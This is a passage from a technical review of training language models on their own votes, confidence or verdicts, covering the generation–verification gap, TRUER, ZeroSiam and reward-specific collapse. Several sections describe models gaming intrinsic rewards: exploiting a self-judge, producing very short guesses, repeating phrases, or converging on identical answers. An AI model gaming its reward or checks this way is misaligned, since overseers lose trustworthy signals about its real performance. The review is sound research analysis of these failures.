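| 7B | 29.09 | 0.79 | 2.09 | −0.07 |
| 72B | 41.45 | 0.28 | 8.82 | 16.99 |

On trivia, a model that didn't know the answer mostly couldn't recognise it either. A Sudoku is easier to check than to solve, but only the largest model in the table benefited, so even that check can still be too hard for the model performing it. The two results are not quite comparable, because the models judged trivia answers without writing out any reasoning but reasoned before judging a Sudoku.

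The benefit also ran out quickly. On school maths problems, Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on answers the models had approved themselves. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. The models also became less likely to find any correct answer in a large number of attempts, perhaps because they had rejected rare but correct answers. Accuracy rose and then levelled off, so this is not collapse, but a continually learning model would need the signal to last much longer.

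These are old models, and Davidson and colleagues' results with newer ones look more favourable. In all eight of their open models, the ability to recognise an invented fact developed before the ability to state it. The gap then narrowed with more exposure to the fact, and in most cases closed. This may explain the near-zero result on trivia. A gap exists only for facts that a model has half learned, and a large set of questions also covers many facts that it has learned well or not at all.

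Their tests of GPT 5.4 show how large the gap can be in that middle range. The model was right 50% of the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When it was shown a score instead, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. If it judged its own answers equally well, its approval would multiply the odds that an answer was correct by 0.80/0.12, or 6.7, and 87% of the answers it approved would be correct.

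That is probably too optimistic. Davidson and colleagues supplied the false scores themselves, whereas a model already rates its own mistakes as plausible. They also did not test whether the models could improve by using their own verdicts.

### Can a model correct itself?

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that language models could not correct their own reasoning without outside help. The finding is best read as a dated warning, because the models are now obsolete and were asked to revise their answers, not trained on verdicts. But more reasoning has not obviously solved the problem. When Davidson and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of current models, neither the accuracy of the answers nor the overall quality of the fact-checking changed meaningfully, though OpenAI's models accepted more true statements and more false ones.

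He et al. provide the most direct evidence about training a model on its own verdicts. They used Countdown, the kind of arithmetic puzzle described earlier, with 4,000 puzzles for training and 1,000 for testing. They prompted two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, to propose expressions and then judge whether each expression used only the given numbers, used each once, and reached the target.

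Both models ended with higher accuracy than when they trained on a confidence reward. Reward accuracy fell until around step 200, then recovered and stayed above 0.5, while the share of truly correct answers kept rising. He and colleagues interpret the dip as an ultimately unsuccessful attempt to exploit the judge. In their majority-vote runs, reward accuracy never recovered.

How much this proves depends on where the reward came from, which the paper leaves unclear. The true scoring function was probably used only to measure the self-judging run, not to train the model. The paper calls the model's verdict the reward used in training, and it includes a separate run with true rewards for comparison. But it also says that the researchers used the true scoring function "for reward score computation", which could mean that the model received true rewards all along. Reward accuracy would then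 have been 100% at every step, and it was not. The wording still allows for some mixture of true and self-judged rewards.

A reward accuracy just above 0.5 is also weak evidence that the judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The smaller model finished with fewer than 60% of the test puzzles correct, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with the true scores on up to about 60% of similar answers. The steady rise in correct answers is better evidence, because a judge that approved everything would give every rollout the same reward, and the model would learn nothing from it.

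The result also depended on how well the model followed instructions. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of two judging prompts. The instruction-trained version of the same model succeeded with both, starting above 60% and ending above 80%. Countdown is about as favourable a task as possible because checking a solution takes a few steps of arithmetic that these models can mostly do, so it would be a mistake to expect the same from a model judging legal advice.

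### What a few labels add

TRUER, a method from Shen and colleagues, combines true answers with a majority vote. It uses a small set of true answers to train a judge, which then corrects the vote on other problems. Given a problem and a proposed solution, the judge writes a short justification and a score from 0 to 9. Its training puts extra weight on popular wrong answers and unpopular right ones, since a vote misjudges both. The judge stays fixed after training.

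When the main model trains on new problems, the judge first scores the most common answer. If the score is 5 or more, that answer becomes the label. Otherwise, the judge scores the second most common answer. If the judge accepts neither, all rollouts get a reward of 0.

Shen and colleagues give the example of 32 rollouts, of which 18 share a wrong answer, 10 are correct and 4 are wrong in other ways. Under a plain vote the average reward is 0.5625, so each of the 18 gets a weight of about +0.44 and each correct rollout gets −0.56 (before any division by the standard deviation). If the judge rejects the 18 and accepts the 10, the correct rollouts get +0.69 and the other 22 get −0.31.

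In all nine combinations of model, judge and test, TRUER ended with higher accuracy and reward accuracy than majority voting alone. Most of these results come from one run each. In the one comparison with three runs per method, Qwen3-1.7B trained on 40 problems from the AMC 2023 competition and averaged 55.4% with majority voting, 60.0% with TRUER and 64.7% with true answers. The judge had learned from only 20 labelled problems, with ten more for calibration.

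The size of the judge may matter as much as the labels. That judge, Qwen3-4B, was larger than the learner it was correcting. On the same test, using a judge the same size as the learner improved on voting by 1.0 point in a single run, compared with 3.3 points for the larger judge in the matching run. The two judges were also trained differently, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

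Majority voting still rewarded wrong answers, most clearly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same competition, where 48% of the rollouts it rewarded over the whole run were wrong. With TRUER, the share was 7%, although the judge had seen labels only from a different maths benchmark. Part of the difference arises because TRUER trained the model better, so it also gave fewer wrong answers.

Shen and colleagues also tried judges without the extra training. In one comparison, such a judge accepted 52% of wrong answers, against 18% after training. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the untrained judge and the learner were both copies of Qwen3-1.7B, so the model was in effect checking itself. The learner finished at 19.0% with the untrained judge (182 of 960 sampled answers correct), 20.2% with plain voting (194) and 21.5% with the trained judge (206). With one run each, these differences are too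 small to show that self-checking did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. In this experiment, the judge improved on plain voting only after it was trained with labels.

### Telling a real check from another vote

A positive generation–verification gap does not by itself show that a model's verdicts contain new information. Shafayat and colleagues define the gap so that any rule for choosing among several answers counts as a verifier, including a majority vote. By that definition, they find a gap on three of their test sets even though the model checks nothing. A judge that only approves popular answers would also have a gap, and training on its verdicts should fail in the same way as training on votes.

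A better test compares answers that are equally popular. If 10 of 32 rollouts agree on an answer to one problem and 10 of 32 agree on an answer to another, the vote cannot tell them apart. Self-checking adds information if the model approves the correct one more often:

P(correct | approved, vote share) > P(correct | vote share)

The most useful cases are problems where the majority answer is wrong but a minority answer is correct, because majority voting and a real check would push training in opposite directions.

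Researchers can then make the same comparison in a training experiment. One copy of a model would train on its own verdicts and another on majority votes, with true answers used only to measure the results. A third copy would train on verdicts shuffled among equally popular answers, which keeps the judge's overall strictness but removes any information beyond the vote. If the first copy outperformed both others and kept improving well past the point where the vote-trained copy declined, the verdicts would have added useful information beyond the vote. The Countdown experiment compares self-judging with a confidence reward and with true rewards, but not with majority votes. TRUER does compare an untrained judge with a vote, but only for 120 updates.

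The researchers would also have to repeat the measurement as the model learns, because updates can damage the judge. Davidson and colleagues trained models on changed answers to facts the models had already learned. The models stopped giving the old answers but still approved them, along with the new ones. A system that relied on its own approval could not then distinguish the outdated answer from the current one.

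## Whether a stronger model or a shorter run avoids collapse

The language models in the experiments so far are small by current standards, and most of the runs that went well were short. A much stronger model might never collapse, or a learner might avoid collapse by stopping early enough. The views differ on the conditions under which either would happen.

If the same-mechanism view is right, a stronger model helps when its pretrained prior gives it confidence that tracks correctness. Such a model starts with more correct majorities, so it gains more from training on them, and for longer. Size helps only if it makes confidence track correctness better, and a long enough run on varied problems still ends in decline. If the errors-that-cancel view is right, a stronger model also helps, because it has fewer wrong majorities to mislead training. But a stream of varied problems should be safer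 than a few problems repeated many times, since repetition lets the same errors build up. If the source-of-signal view is right, a stronger model has an advantage mainly when it grades its own work, and run length matters much less when an outside check supplies the reward.

### Families and training stages

He et al. trained two pairs of related models on the DAPO maths problems with a majority-vote reward. In the first pair, the base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had a reward accuracy near zero by step 200, while its fine-tuned relative, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, stayed above 0.8 throughout. In the second pair, the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, failed by step 40, while a fine-tuned version, Tulu 3, improved at first and collapsed later.

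A model can have a reward accuracy above 0.8 without solving anything, because scattered wrong answers still earn mostly correct rewards. If eight rollouts give eight different wrong answers, for example, reward accuracy is 87.5%. The fine-tuned Qwen model, however, did solve some problems. Between 30% and 60% of its rollouts matched the majority, and fewer than 20% of its rewards were wrong, so at least 10% to 40% of its rollouts must have been correct.

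A bigger reservation is that the fine-tuned model's training may have ended too soon to show collapse. With the default single pass through the data, it lasts about 270 steps of 64 problems each. The most stable run that He and colleagues managed with Qwen3-1.7B-Base did not collapse until around step 1,000.

It is also unclear whether fine-tuning was what helped. In a wider comparison of eleven models, the maths-specialised base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was also stable, although it had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B was not stable, and its rollouts agreed completely by step 180, as did those of the plain base model. The order was different among the Llama models, where the base model failed first, then the maths-specialised one, then the fine-tuned one, and finally the instruction-tuned one. Since every Llama model eventually collapsed, no stage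 of training reliably prevented collapse in both families.

He and colleagues also found Qwen3 models more stable than Qwen2.5 models of similar size. They suggest that the newer models' confidence is a better guide to correctness. The same-mechanism view depends on this being true, but they did not measure it.

### How long a model lasts

He et al. measure these differences by the *model collapse step*, the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% under a majority-vote reward.

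That threshold marks a very late stage, because reward accuracy falls below 1% only if nearly all rollouts on nearly all problems agree on a wrong answer. Test accuracy may have started to fall much earlier.

They measured the collapse step for seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, using settings that cause collapse quickly (eight rollouts per problem and a separate weight update for each problem). The models lasted 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. Their cost estimate assumes 32 problems per step, so the earliest collapse came after about 450 problems and the latest after about 6,200. Even the longest-lasting model had trained on little more than a third of the training set.

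The models that lasted longer before collapsing also gained more on AIME 2024 when He and colleagues trained them on true answers. Trainers could use the collapse step to choose a base model, because finding it took less than a fifth of the tokens of full training and required no answer key. The ranking of the models also stayed fairly stable across changes in the number of rollouts or the size of each update.

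However, there are only seven models, and their values form two clusters, from 14 to 22 and from 112 to 195. A strong correlation could come almost entirely from the gap between the clusters, and that gap might reflect a difference in maths training more than anything specific to collapse.

The correlation is consistent with both views. He et al. take it as evidence that the pretrained prior determines how long a model lasts. Wilson et al.'s formula also predicts that a stronger model lasts longer, but for a different reason. If the true-answer gradients on different problems point in similar directions, a model learns quickly from true labels, and the same alignment reduces misdirection when the labels come from votes. Even so, all seven models eventually collapsed.

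### Size

Larger models collapsed sooner in the direct comparisons. He et al. found that Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable much longer than Qwen3-4B-Base. Among the OctoThinker models, which are versions of Llama with extra maths training, the 3-billion-parameter model outlasted the 8-billion-parameter one by about 40 steps. He et al. suggest that larger models reach a degenerate solution sooner because they have more capacity to fit noisy rewards.

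Two pairs are weak evidence for a rule about size, and the comparison may have favoured the small models because He et al. tuned their training settings on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. A learning rate that suits that model may be too high for a larger one.

By contrast, when Wang and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on multiple-choice maths, the two smaller models got worse and the 7-billion-parameter model improved. But Shafayat and colleagues saw a 14-billion-parameter model collapse on DAPO. The effect of size probably depends on how hard the problems are for the model, and these studies did not hold that difficulty constant.

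A brief search turned up no long training run that used votes or confidence as the reward on a model of 30 billion parameters or more, though such runs may exist. The closest evidence is from Song and colleagues, who trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on answers the models had approved themselves. Models of every size stopped improving within two or three rounds, but none collapsed. No public experiment seems to cover frontier models, so any claim about them is an extrapolation from models many times smaller.

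### Stronger vision models

Image classifiers give another way to look at starting strength. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSiam*, ran Tent on five networks. Their average accuracies on three kinds of severe noise, in per cent, were:

| Network | No adaptation | Tent |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| ViT-Base | 8.1 | 29.0 |
| ResNet-50 (group normalisation) | 18.6 | 5.5 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 23.7 | 32.1 |
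| Swin-Tiny | 25.8 | 24.2 |

The first two networks are a smaller and a larger version of the same vision transformer. The smaller one started almost useless on noise and got worse, while the larger one more than tripled its accuracy. This fits Chen and colleagues' explanation that a weak model's guesses give it unreliable gradients. But the ResNet started with more than twice ViT-Base's accuracy and lost most of it. Starting accuracy may help predict how two versions of one design will do, but it does not predict how different designs will compare.

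Vision-language models are a closer test of broad pretraining. CLIP, the best-known example, was trained on pictures paired with text and classifies a picture by finding the class description that best matches it. The original CLIP models have fewer than a billion parameters, so their strength comes more from broad pretraining than from size.

CLIP's training does not protect it from collapse. According to *CAMA* (2026), image corruption makes CLIP's features for different images more similar, which biases its predictions towards some classes. Entropy minimisation then strengthens the bias until the predictions collapse. The paper proposes adding an alignment term to counter the bias, but the two terms must be balanced carefully. If entropy minimisation dominates, the bias grows, and if alignment dominates, the model hardly adapts.

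Many successful methods for vision-language models avoid collapse by not running for long. *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025), a survey, describes test-time prompt tuning as the first method of this kind. Prompt tuning makes many randomly altered copies of a single picture, keeps the confident predictions and averages them. It then adjusts the text prompt, not the network, to lower the entropy of that average. Each picture gets its own optimised prompt, so errors cannot build up from one picture to the next. The method's success is therefore not evidence that a strong model can go through a long run of weight updates without collapsing.

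### A few problems or many

A longer run usually also means more problems. He and colleagues separated the two by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base for exactly 600 steps of 32 problems on sets of different sizes, with a majority-vote reward:

| Problems in the set | Passes in 600 steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | stable |
| 128 | 150 | stable |
| 512 | 37.5 | failed |
| 2,048 | 9.4 | failed |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | failed |
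| 16,384 | 1.2 | failed |

"Failed" here means that the majority-vote reward diverged from the true reward. He et al. repeated the three smallest settings with three random seeds. Training on 32 problems never collapsed, while training on 512 always did. Every setting used the same number of steps, so step count cannot explain the difference.

He and colleagues' explanation is that training on a small set changes the model only locally. In support, they report that the KL divergence from the original model, averaged over the training problems, reached only 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems and about twice that on 512.

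The KL divergence of 0.057 is probably an average per token. Moving all the probability to an answer that starts at probability p produces a KL divergence of at least log(1/p). On 32 problems the rollouts came to agree almost completely, so a divergence of 0.057 for whole answers would mean that they already agreed about 94% of the time before training. A small base model's rollouts agree far less often than that on competition problems. The ratio between the runs may still be informative, but the small absolute value doesn't mean that the model barely changed.

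A simpler explanation for why small sets might be safe is that a problem drops out of the update once all its rollouts agree. If each rollout gives the majority answer with probability 0.9, all eight agree 43% of the time. At 0.99, they agree 92% of the time. The run on 32 problems reached agreement quickly, so there was probably almost nothing left to learn in many of its 600 steps, and it may effectively have been a short run.

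Under the errors-that-cancel view, more varied problems should make training safer, but they did not here. Repeating 32 problems 600 times should have been the worst case for accumulating errors, yet it was the safe one. However, errors can accumulate only while updates continue, and on 32 problems the updates may have nearly stopped. The larger sets also had limited opportunity to cancel errors, because each update used only 32 problems. Wilson and colleagues estimated that the shared part of the true-answer gradients starts to dominate only at 37 to 66 prompts.

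He et al. also trained the same model directly on the 40 problems of the AMC 2023 test, using all 40 in every step. The majority-vote reward and the true reward both rose and then levelled off. Accuracy improved on AMC 2023 and on AIME 2024, which was not used in training. In a run on the full DAPO set with the same batch size, performance rose and then fell as usual.

The most surprising result is that accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 rose when the model trained on 32 problems selected for having wrong majorities. For each DAPO problem, 64 answers were sampled from the original model, and the problem was kept if more than 40% of them agreed on the same wrong answer. Training used only eight rollouts per problem. One or two votes were correct in a few early steps, but none were after step 100, and the model became more and more consistent in its mistakes.

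The same-mechanism view can explain this gain only if small sets are an exception. The errors-that-cancel view explains it more directly, since 32 unrelated mistakes have little in common that could damage the answers to other problems. Training on them may even help, because every vote favours rollouts that end in a readable answer. He and colleagues did not separate better formatting from better mathematics in this run, so the gain does not show that the model learned to reason from wrong labels.

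A continual learner can soon encounter many more tasks than one small test contains. Kongsilp's nightly learner attempts 30 tasks a day. If all of them were new, it would pass 128 tasks on the fifth day and 512 on the eighteenth. New tasks also keep producing disagreement, so training would not settle as it probably did on 32 problems. A system could train a separate adapter on each small group of tasks and then discard it. That might be safe for the reasons He and colleagues give, but the system would not retain what it learned from one group to the next.

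### Changing the training method

Chen and colleagues built ZeroSiam to allow entropy minimisation without collapse. The method makes two predictions from the same features of a picture. The target prediction, q, comes from the ordinary classifier and serves as the answer. The online prediction, p, passes through one extra linear layer first. That layer initially changes nothing, so the two predictions start out identical. Training adjusts the extra layer and the network's scales and shifts to lower

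H(p) + D(p‖q) + D(q‖p)

while treating q as a constant. The first term is Tent's objective. The other two penalise the online prediction for moving away from the target.

Suppose the target gives cat 0.6 and dog 0.4, and the online prediction starts at the same values. If the prediction moves to 0.9 and 0.1, its entropy falls from 0.673 to 0.325, but the two penalties add 0.226 and 0.311, so the total rises to 0.862. The total is lowest when the online prediction for cat is about 0.69, whereas Tent would keep pushing the prediction towards certainty.

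The extra layer learns easily, so it tends to pick up crude shortcuts first, such as raising the score of one class for every picture. The shortcut makes the two predictions differ, and the penalty then counteracts it. When Chen and colleagues let gradients flow into the target as well, a ResNet-50's average accuracy dropped from 51.6% to 20.5%.

The design does not remove the degenerate solution, although Chen and colleagues say it does. If both predictions put full confidence in "cat" for every picture, all three terms are zero, the lowest possible value. Both predictions also depend on the same scales and shifts, so the target can follow when the online prediction changes. Chen and colleagues' proof that the entropy stays above zero assumes that the target has not collapsed, which is part of what the proof needs to show. ZeroSiam makes collapse harder to reach, but only experiments can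 show how much harder.

The image experiments are encouraging. In one test, Chen and colleagues adapted five networks only on pictures that the networks had initially misclassified, then tested them on all pictures. Average accuracy was 29.0% without adaptation, 21.7% with Tent and 52.0% with ZeroSiam. Repeated passes over the same pictures lowered Tent's accuracy from 47.9% after the first pass to 41.3% after the fifth, while ZeroSiam's rose from 62.6% to 65.7%.

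ZeroSiam revived a network that had already collapsed on four of seven corruptions, though this required a random change to the extra layer at the start. Tent had altered only scales and shifts, so most of what the network had learned was still there. But the longest stream in these tests had 750,000 pictures, a tenth of the length at which ETA and other methods that had seemed sound failed.

Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a LoRA adapter to lower the entropy of the first eight tokens of each answer, on four sets of 30 to 1,200 problems. Average accuracy rose from 24.6% to 28.6%, compared with 25.4% for Tent. Nearly two-thirds of the gain came from AIME 2024, where the model solved four problems instead of one. The average gain on the other three sets was 1.9 points.

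None of the methods in that comparison collapsed, including plain Tent, whose largest loss was 0.8 points. The test therefore shows only that ZeroSiam may help a language model a little, not that it keeps the model from collapsing.

### Holding the model near its starting point

A more basic limitation of a KL penalty is that one strong enough to hold the model in place would also limit what a continual learner can learn. The weak penalty that He and colleagues tried barely delayed collapse under majority voting, and it did not prevent collapse with most confidence rewards.

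By the formula for the optimum, a penalty weak enough to let a model learn an unlikely new fact is also too weak to hold back a popular mistake. If the original model gives the new fact a probability of 1% and stating it earns a reward of 1, raising that probability to 90% means multiplying the odds by 891, which requires a β of about 0.15. With the same β and reward, a wrong majority answer rises from 40% to 99.8%. A β of 1 would hold the wrong answer at 64%, but the new fact would reach only 2.7%. The penalty depends on how far the model has moved, not on whether the move was an improvement, so it restrains new knowledge, which has a low probability under the original model, far more than a popular mistake.

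Resets have the same weakness in a more extreme form. Mishra's method compares the prediction entropy H with its running average μ and standard deviation σ, and it resets the classifier when

|H − μ| / σ > k

The best threshold in his tests was k = 2.5. A second version tracks the KL divergence between current and earlier predictions in the same way. Either version can return to the original weights θ₀ or make a soft reset, which goes only part of the way:

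θ ← λθ₀ + (1 − λ)θ

A soft reset looks more suitable for a continual learner because it keeps some of what the model has learned. In Mishra's main comparison, however, soft resets averaged only about 41.7%, no better than resets on a fixed schedule, while his full resets reached 44.2% with the entropy signal and 43.8% with the KL signal. (In a separate test of different values of λ, he reports up to 44.3% for soft resets, which does not match the main comparison.)

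Soft resets also quickly erase what a model has learned. With λ = 0.5, each reset halves every earlier change to the weights, so only about 3% of a change remains after five resets. In a language model, a fact could become unusable well before then.

The trigger could also make a language model discard knowledge it still needs. A classifier's adjustment to fog is of little use once fog gives way to snow. But when a user moves from tax questions to poetry, the entropy of the model's answers may jump just as sharply, even though the model should retain what it learned about tax. Mishra tested only a ResNet-50 and left large models to future work.

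A classifier soon recovers from a reset because the conditions it needs to adapt to are still present in its input. A language model can recover a conversation or a correction from last month only if there is a record of it outside the weights. With a complete record, developers could retrain from the original model at regular intervals, which would limit how far errors can build up. The record would then serve as the long-term memory, and the updated weights would be temporary because each retraining would replace them.

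A trainer could lose less by saving the adapter every night and returning to the last version that passed a test. Shafayat and colleagues found that true answers for 1% of the problems were enough to choose when to stop, so the test need not be large. Returning to an earlier version would not fix the training signal, though, and a model that resumes training with the same kind of reward may decline again. Wang and colleagues instead add a cache to their method to reduce forgetting during long online runs.

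Any remedy has to act before correct answers become too rare in the model's samples. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a failure in which a corrupted consensus reinforces wrong behaviour. If the correct answer has a probability of 10%, it is missing from a sample of eight rollouts 43% of the time, and at 1% it is missing 92% of the time. At that point, there would rarely be a correct rollout to reward even with true labels, and going back to an earlier version of the model may be the only practical remedy.

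### How to tell delay from escape

These results all fit the idea that stronger models, small training sets and better methods only postpone collapse. Researchers could test this with models of several sizes from one family and a stream of problems that never repeats. One copy of each model would learn from majority votes, another would learn from true answers, and a third would stay unchanged. Researchers would need to tune the learning rate for each size. In a second set of runs, larger models would get harder problems, so that the majority vote started out wrong equally often at every size. This would separate the effect of size from that of starting accuracy.

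The researchers would also need to record how many prompts still produce mixed rewards, since a model may be stable only because it has stopped updating. They could measure drift as the KL divergence from the original model on problems outside the stream.

If strength only delays collapse, strong and weak models should collapse after a similar amount of drift, but strong models should take more steps to drift that far. Halving the learning rate should then roughly double the time to collapse. If a strong model avoids collapse, its drift should level off even as it continues to receive mixed rewards, and its accuracy should stay above that of the unchanged copy. A flat curve would be good evidence of this only if the run lasted many times longer than the weakest model took to collapse, perhaps ten times.

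## How failure shows when the output is text

A collapsing classifier tends to assign every picture to the same class. A language model that writes freely has no fixed set of classes, but this mostly changes the form of the failure rather than preventing it. Some of the new forms are harder to notice.

### Models that read text but do not write it

Some language models read text but choose their answer from a limited set, which puts them between classifiers and models that generate text. In *CTTA-T*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried methods from image classification on such models. Most of their tests use XLM-RoBERTa-Base, a multilingual model trained to answer questions about English passages. It marks where the answer begins and ends in the passage, so the possible positions act as its classes.

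They built streams of 7 or 11 tasks. Some questions contained typing, speech-recognition or translation errors, some were in Spanish, Chinese or Arabic, and others came from search and trivia collections. The model answered 16 questions, updated itself and moved on, without returning to its original weights between tasks. Each set of tasks ran in three different orders. These are the average shares of exactly correct answers over all six streams, in per cent, for the ordinary model and for a version with extra training for robustness:

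| Method | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 54.23 | 58.45 |
| Tent | 26.81 | 43.01 |
| CoTTA | 39.09 | 53.90 |
| Ranked entropy minimisation | 40.60 | 50.00 |
| SoTTA | 40.88 | 50.20 |
| SAR | 52.11 | 55.25 |
| CTTA-T | 55.86 | 59.41 |

SoTTA, another image method, keeps a class-balanced buffer of samples. All five image methods averaged below the un-adapted model. Tent's result depended heavily on task order. With the ordinary model, it scored 36.0% on one order of the 11 tasks and 8.3% on another.

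Liu and colleagues say that Tent drifted towards a trivial solution that favoured particular classes. Their evidence is the fall in accuracy, which does not show which answers the model gave instead. They also used one learning rate for every method and took the other settings from each method's original paper, so poor tuning may explain part of the failure.

The paper's own method gains only one or two points and depends on a partial reset. It follows CoTTA's student-and-teacher design and repeatedly resets a random share of the teacher's weights to their original values. Without that step, the ordinary model averaged 47.63%, well below the average with no adaptation.

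Only one of their streams has a few fixed classes. In it, a model trained to judge English film reviews as positive or negative then adapted to reviews in other languages. On Japanese reviews, CoTTA, SoTTA and SAR scored between 34.6% and 39.9%, against 44.1% without adaptation. On Russian reviews, they scored between 57.5% and 61.6%, against 64.8%. These losses are milder than those in question answering, but this comparison omits Tent, which had the worst average on the other streams.

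### Why each reward fails in its own way

A model that writes its own text has more ways to earn a reward without solving the problem. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO maths problems with five intrinsic rewards, tuning the settings separately for each. The failures took three forms: very short answers, repetition and a slow decline.

The short answers came from rewarding the probability of the whole rollout, which is the product of its token probabilities:

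r(y) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each extra token multiplies the reward by a number below 1. Suppose a model writes seven worked solutions of 300 tokens, with a probability of 0.99 per token, and one bare guess of 10 tokens, with a probability of 0.9 per token. Each worked solution gets a reward of 0.99³⁰⁰, or 0.049, and the guess gets 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349. Subtracting the average reward of 0.086 gives the guess a weight of +0.26 and each worked solution a weight of −0.04. The update therefore favours the guess, even though the model gave each token in it a lower probability. The worked solutions would need a probability of about 0.9965 per token to get the same reward as the guess.

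He and colleagues suggest that correcting for length, such as by using the average log-probability, would reduce this bias. But they already tested that reward, and it failed through repetition instead, as did the reward for low average token entropy.

Rewarding low average entropy encourages repetition because easily predicted tokens lower the average. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5, and the model then repeats a phrase for another 400 tokens. A phrase becomes easy to predict after a few repetitions, so suppose these tokens have an entropy of 0.01 each. The average entropy falls to (50 + 4)/500 = 0.108, and the reward rises from −0.5 to −0.108 although the solution is the same. Using the product of token probabilities as the reward would not encourage this repetition, because the extra tokens can only lower the product.

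Self-certainty is also an average over tokens, yet it declined slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data. He and colleagues call it less aggressive because it measures distance from a uniform distribution. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the distance at each position is

D(U‖p) = −log V − (1/V) Σ log p(v), summed over the vocabulary

Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, however unlikely the token is. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, moving the probabilities of the two leading tokens from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.1 changes self-certainty by less than 0.00001 but lowers entropy by 0.348. Self-certainty therefore mostly reflects how firmly the model rules out thousands of implausible tokens. It puts little direct pressure on the choice between two plausible ones, which may be why it did less damage.

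A majority vote depends only on the final answers. He et al. think this is why majority voting degraded slowly, since repeating a phrase earns no extra reward. The text can still change in any way that makes the final answers more likely to agree.

### Shorter answers under majority voting

*SPINE* (Wu, George and colleagues, 2025) reports that as models trained on majority votes, the reward kept rising while responses became shorter and single-answer accuracy eventually fell. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the reward quickly reached its maximum of 1, meaning the rollouts agreed on nearly every question.

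Wu and colleagues call this collapse, but the models still scored higher than before training. On GPQA, Qwen3-1.7B rose from 9.1% to 29.9%, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 4.1% to 25.4%. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The un-adapted models probably often failed to give a readable choice, and the second model's whole gain could come from learning to name a letter. A model that named the same letter every time would do about as well, so a higher score here could come from degenerate output.

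Shorter answers are not always a bad sign. When Zuo and colleagues trained a model on easy maths problems, its answers shrank to about a quarter of their original length while its accuracy rose.

Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to updating on every token equally. They argue that most tokens continue a thought, while a minority with high entropy mark points where the reasoning could change direction. Their method updates on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy and penalises entropy at those tokens when it leaves a set range. On GPQA, the selective updates raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 29.9% to 34.5%, and adding the penalty raised it to 36.0%. Responses became only slightly shorter. These results come from a single random seed.

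### When correct answers disappear

A model can also keep writing fluent, varied answers while more and more of them are wrong. To see how this happens, *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) compared the share of correct rollouts for each problem at the start and end of training. The researchers trained three models on four maths benchmarks by majority vote, with 64 votes per problem and 30 or 60 passes through each benchmark.

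They count a problem as degraded if at least half of its rollouts were correct at first and that share later fell by more than 20 points. They count it as learned if the share rose from below 15% to at least 50%. The results for MATH-500, in per cent of problems, were:

| Model | Degraded | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | 0.4 |

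The definitions exaggerate the contrast, because a problem that improves from 30% to 100% is classed as "no significant change" rather than as learned. The damage to the Llama model is still severe, since its degraded problems lost 63 points on average.

The researchers also tracked how often the correct answer won the vote on problems that ended up degraded or had been almost always wrong. For the Llama model on MATH-500, the correct answer won about 58% of the time at first and almost never in the last third of training. They call the early period, when correct answers can still win, the extinction window.

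The window can close suddenly because a modest drop in the correct answer's probability can remove nearly all the updates that would have reinforced that answer. Suppose only two answers compete for 64 votes. If the correct one has a probability of 45%, it still wins an outright majority about 18% of the time, but at 35% it wins less than 1% of the time. This process differs from the one in He and colleagues' theorem, where the first winner keeps winning, because here the correct answer started ahead on many problems and then lost its lead.

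The overall effect is uncertain because two of the paper's results do not match. The changes reported for individual problems imply that fewer than a third of the Llama model's rollouts on MATH-500 were correct at the end, but in the main results its accuracy rises from 43.9% to 52.1%. The 52.1% might come from an earlier checkpoint, but the paper does not explain the difference. If the figures for individual problems are right, the model ended below its starting accuracy. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, measured 57.4% for the same model and benchmark, but their run had only about a third as many steps.

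In the extinction study, the damage was worst when a model was good enough to produce plausible wrong answers but not good enough to recover from them. The number of problems may matter too. Excluding problems it could hardly solve at the start, the Llama model got worse on about 95% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 36% of problems in AMC, which has only 83. He et al. likewise found that training was stable on 128 problems but failed on 512. In the extinction study, however, more problems also meant more updates, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

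To preserve correct answers, the researchers gave a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes. They also reduced the reward on problems where the majority kept changing, and skipped some updates once a disputed answer had settled. The share of MATH-500 problems on which the Llama model got worse fell from 60.2% to 28.0%. Popular wrong answers can also earn the minority reward, and accuracy fell when the researchers made it too large.

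### Whether low entropy gives a warning

The low-entropy alarm that SAR uses for classifiers would catch some text failures and miss others:

| Failure | Average token entropy | A more direct sign |
|---|---|---|
| Very short answers from the probability reward | falls | length |
| Repetition from averaged confidence rewards | falls | repeated phrases |
| Short answers from voting on GPQA | rises erratically | length, with agreement near 100% |
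| Incoherent text that always ends in the same answer | can stay high | the same answer to different questions |
| A different wrong answer to each question | can look normal | comparison with true answers |

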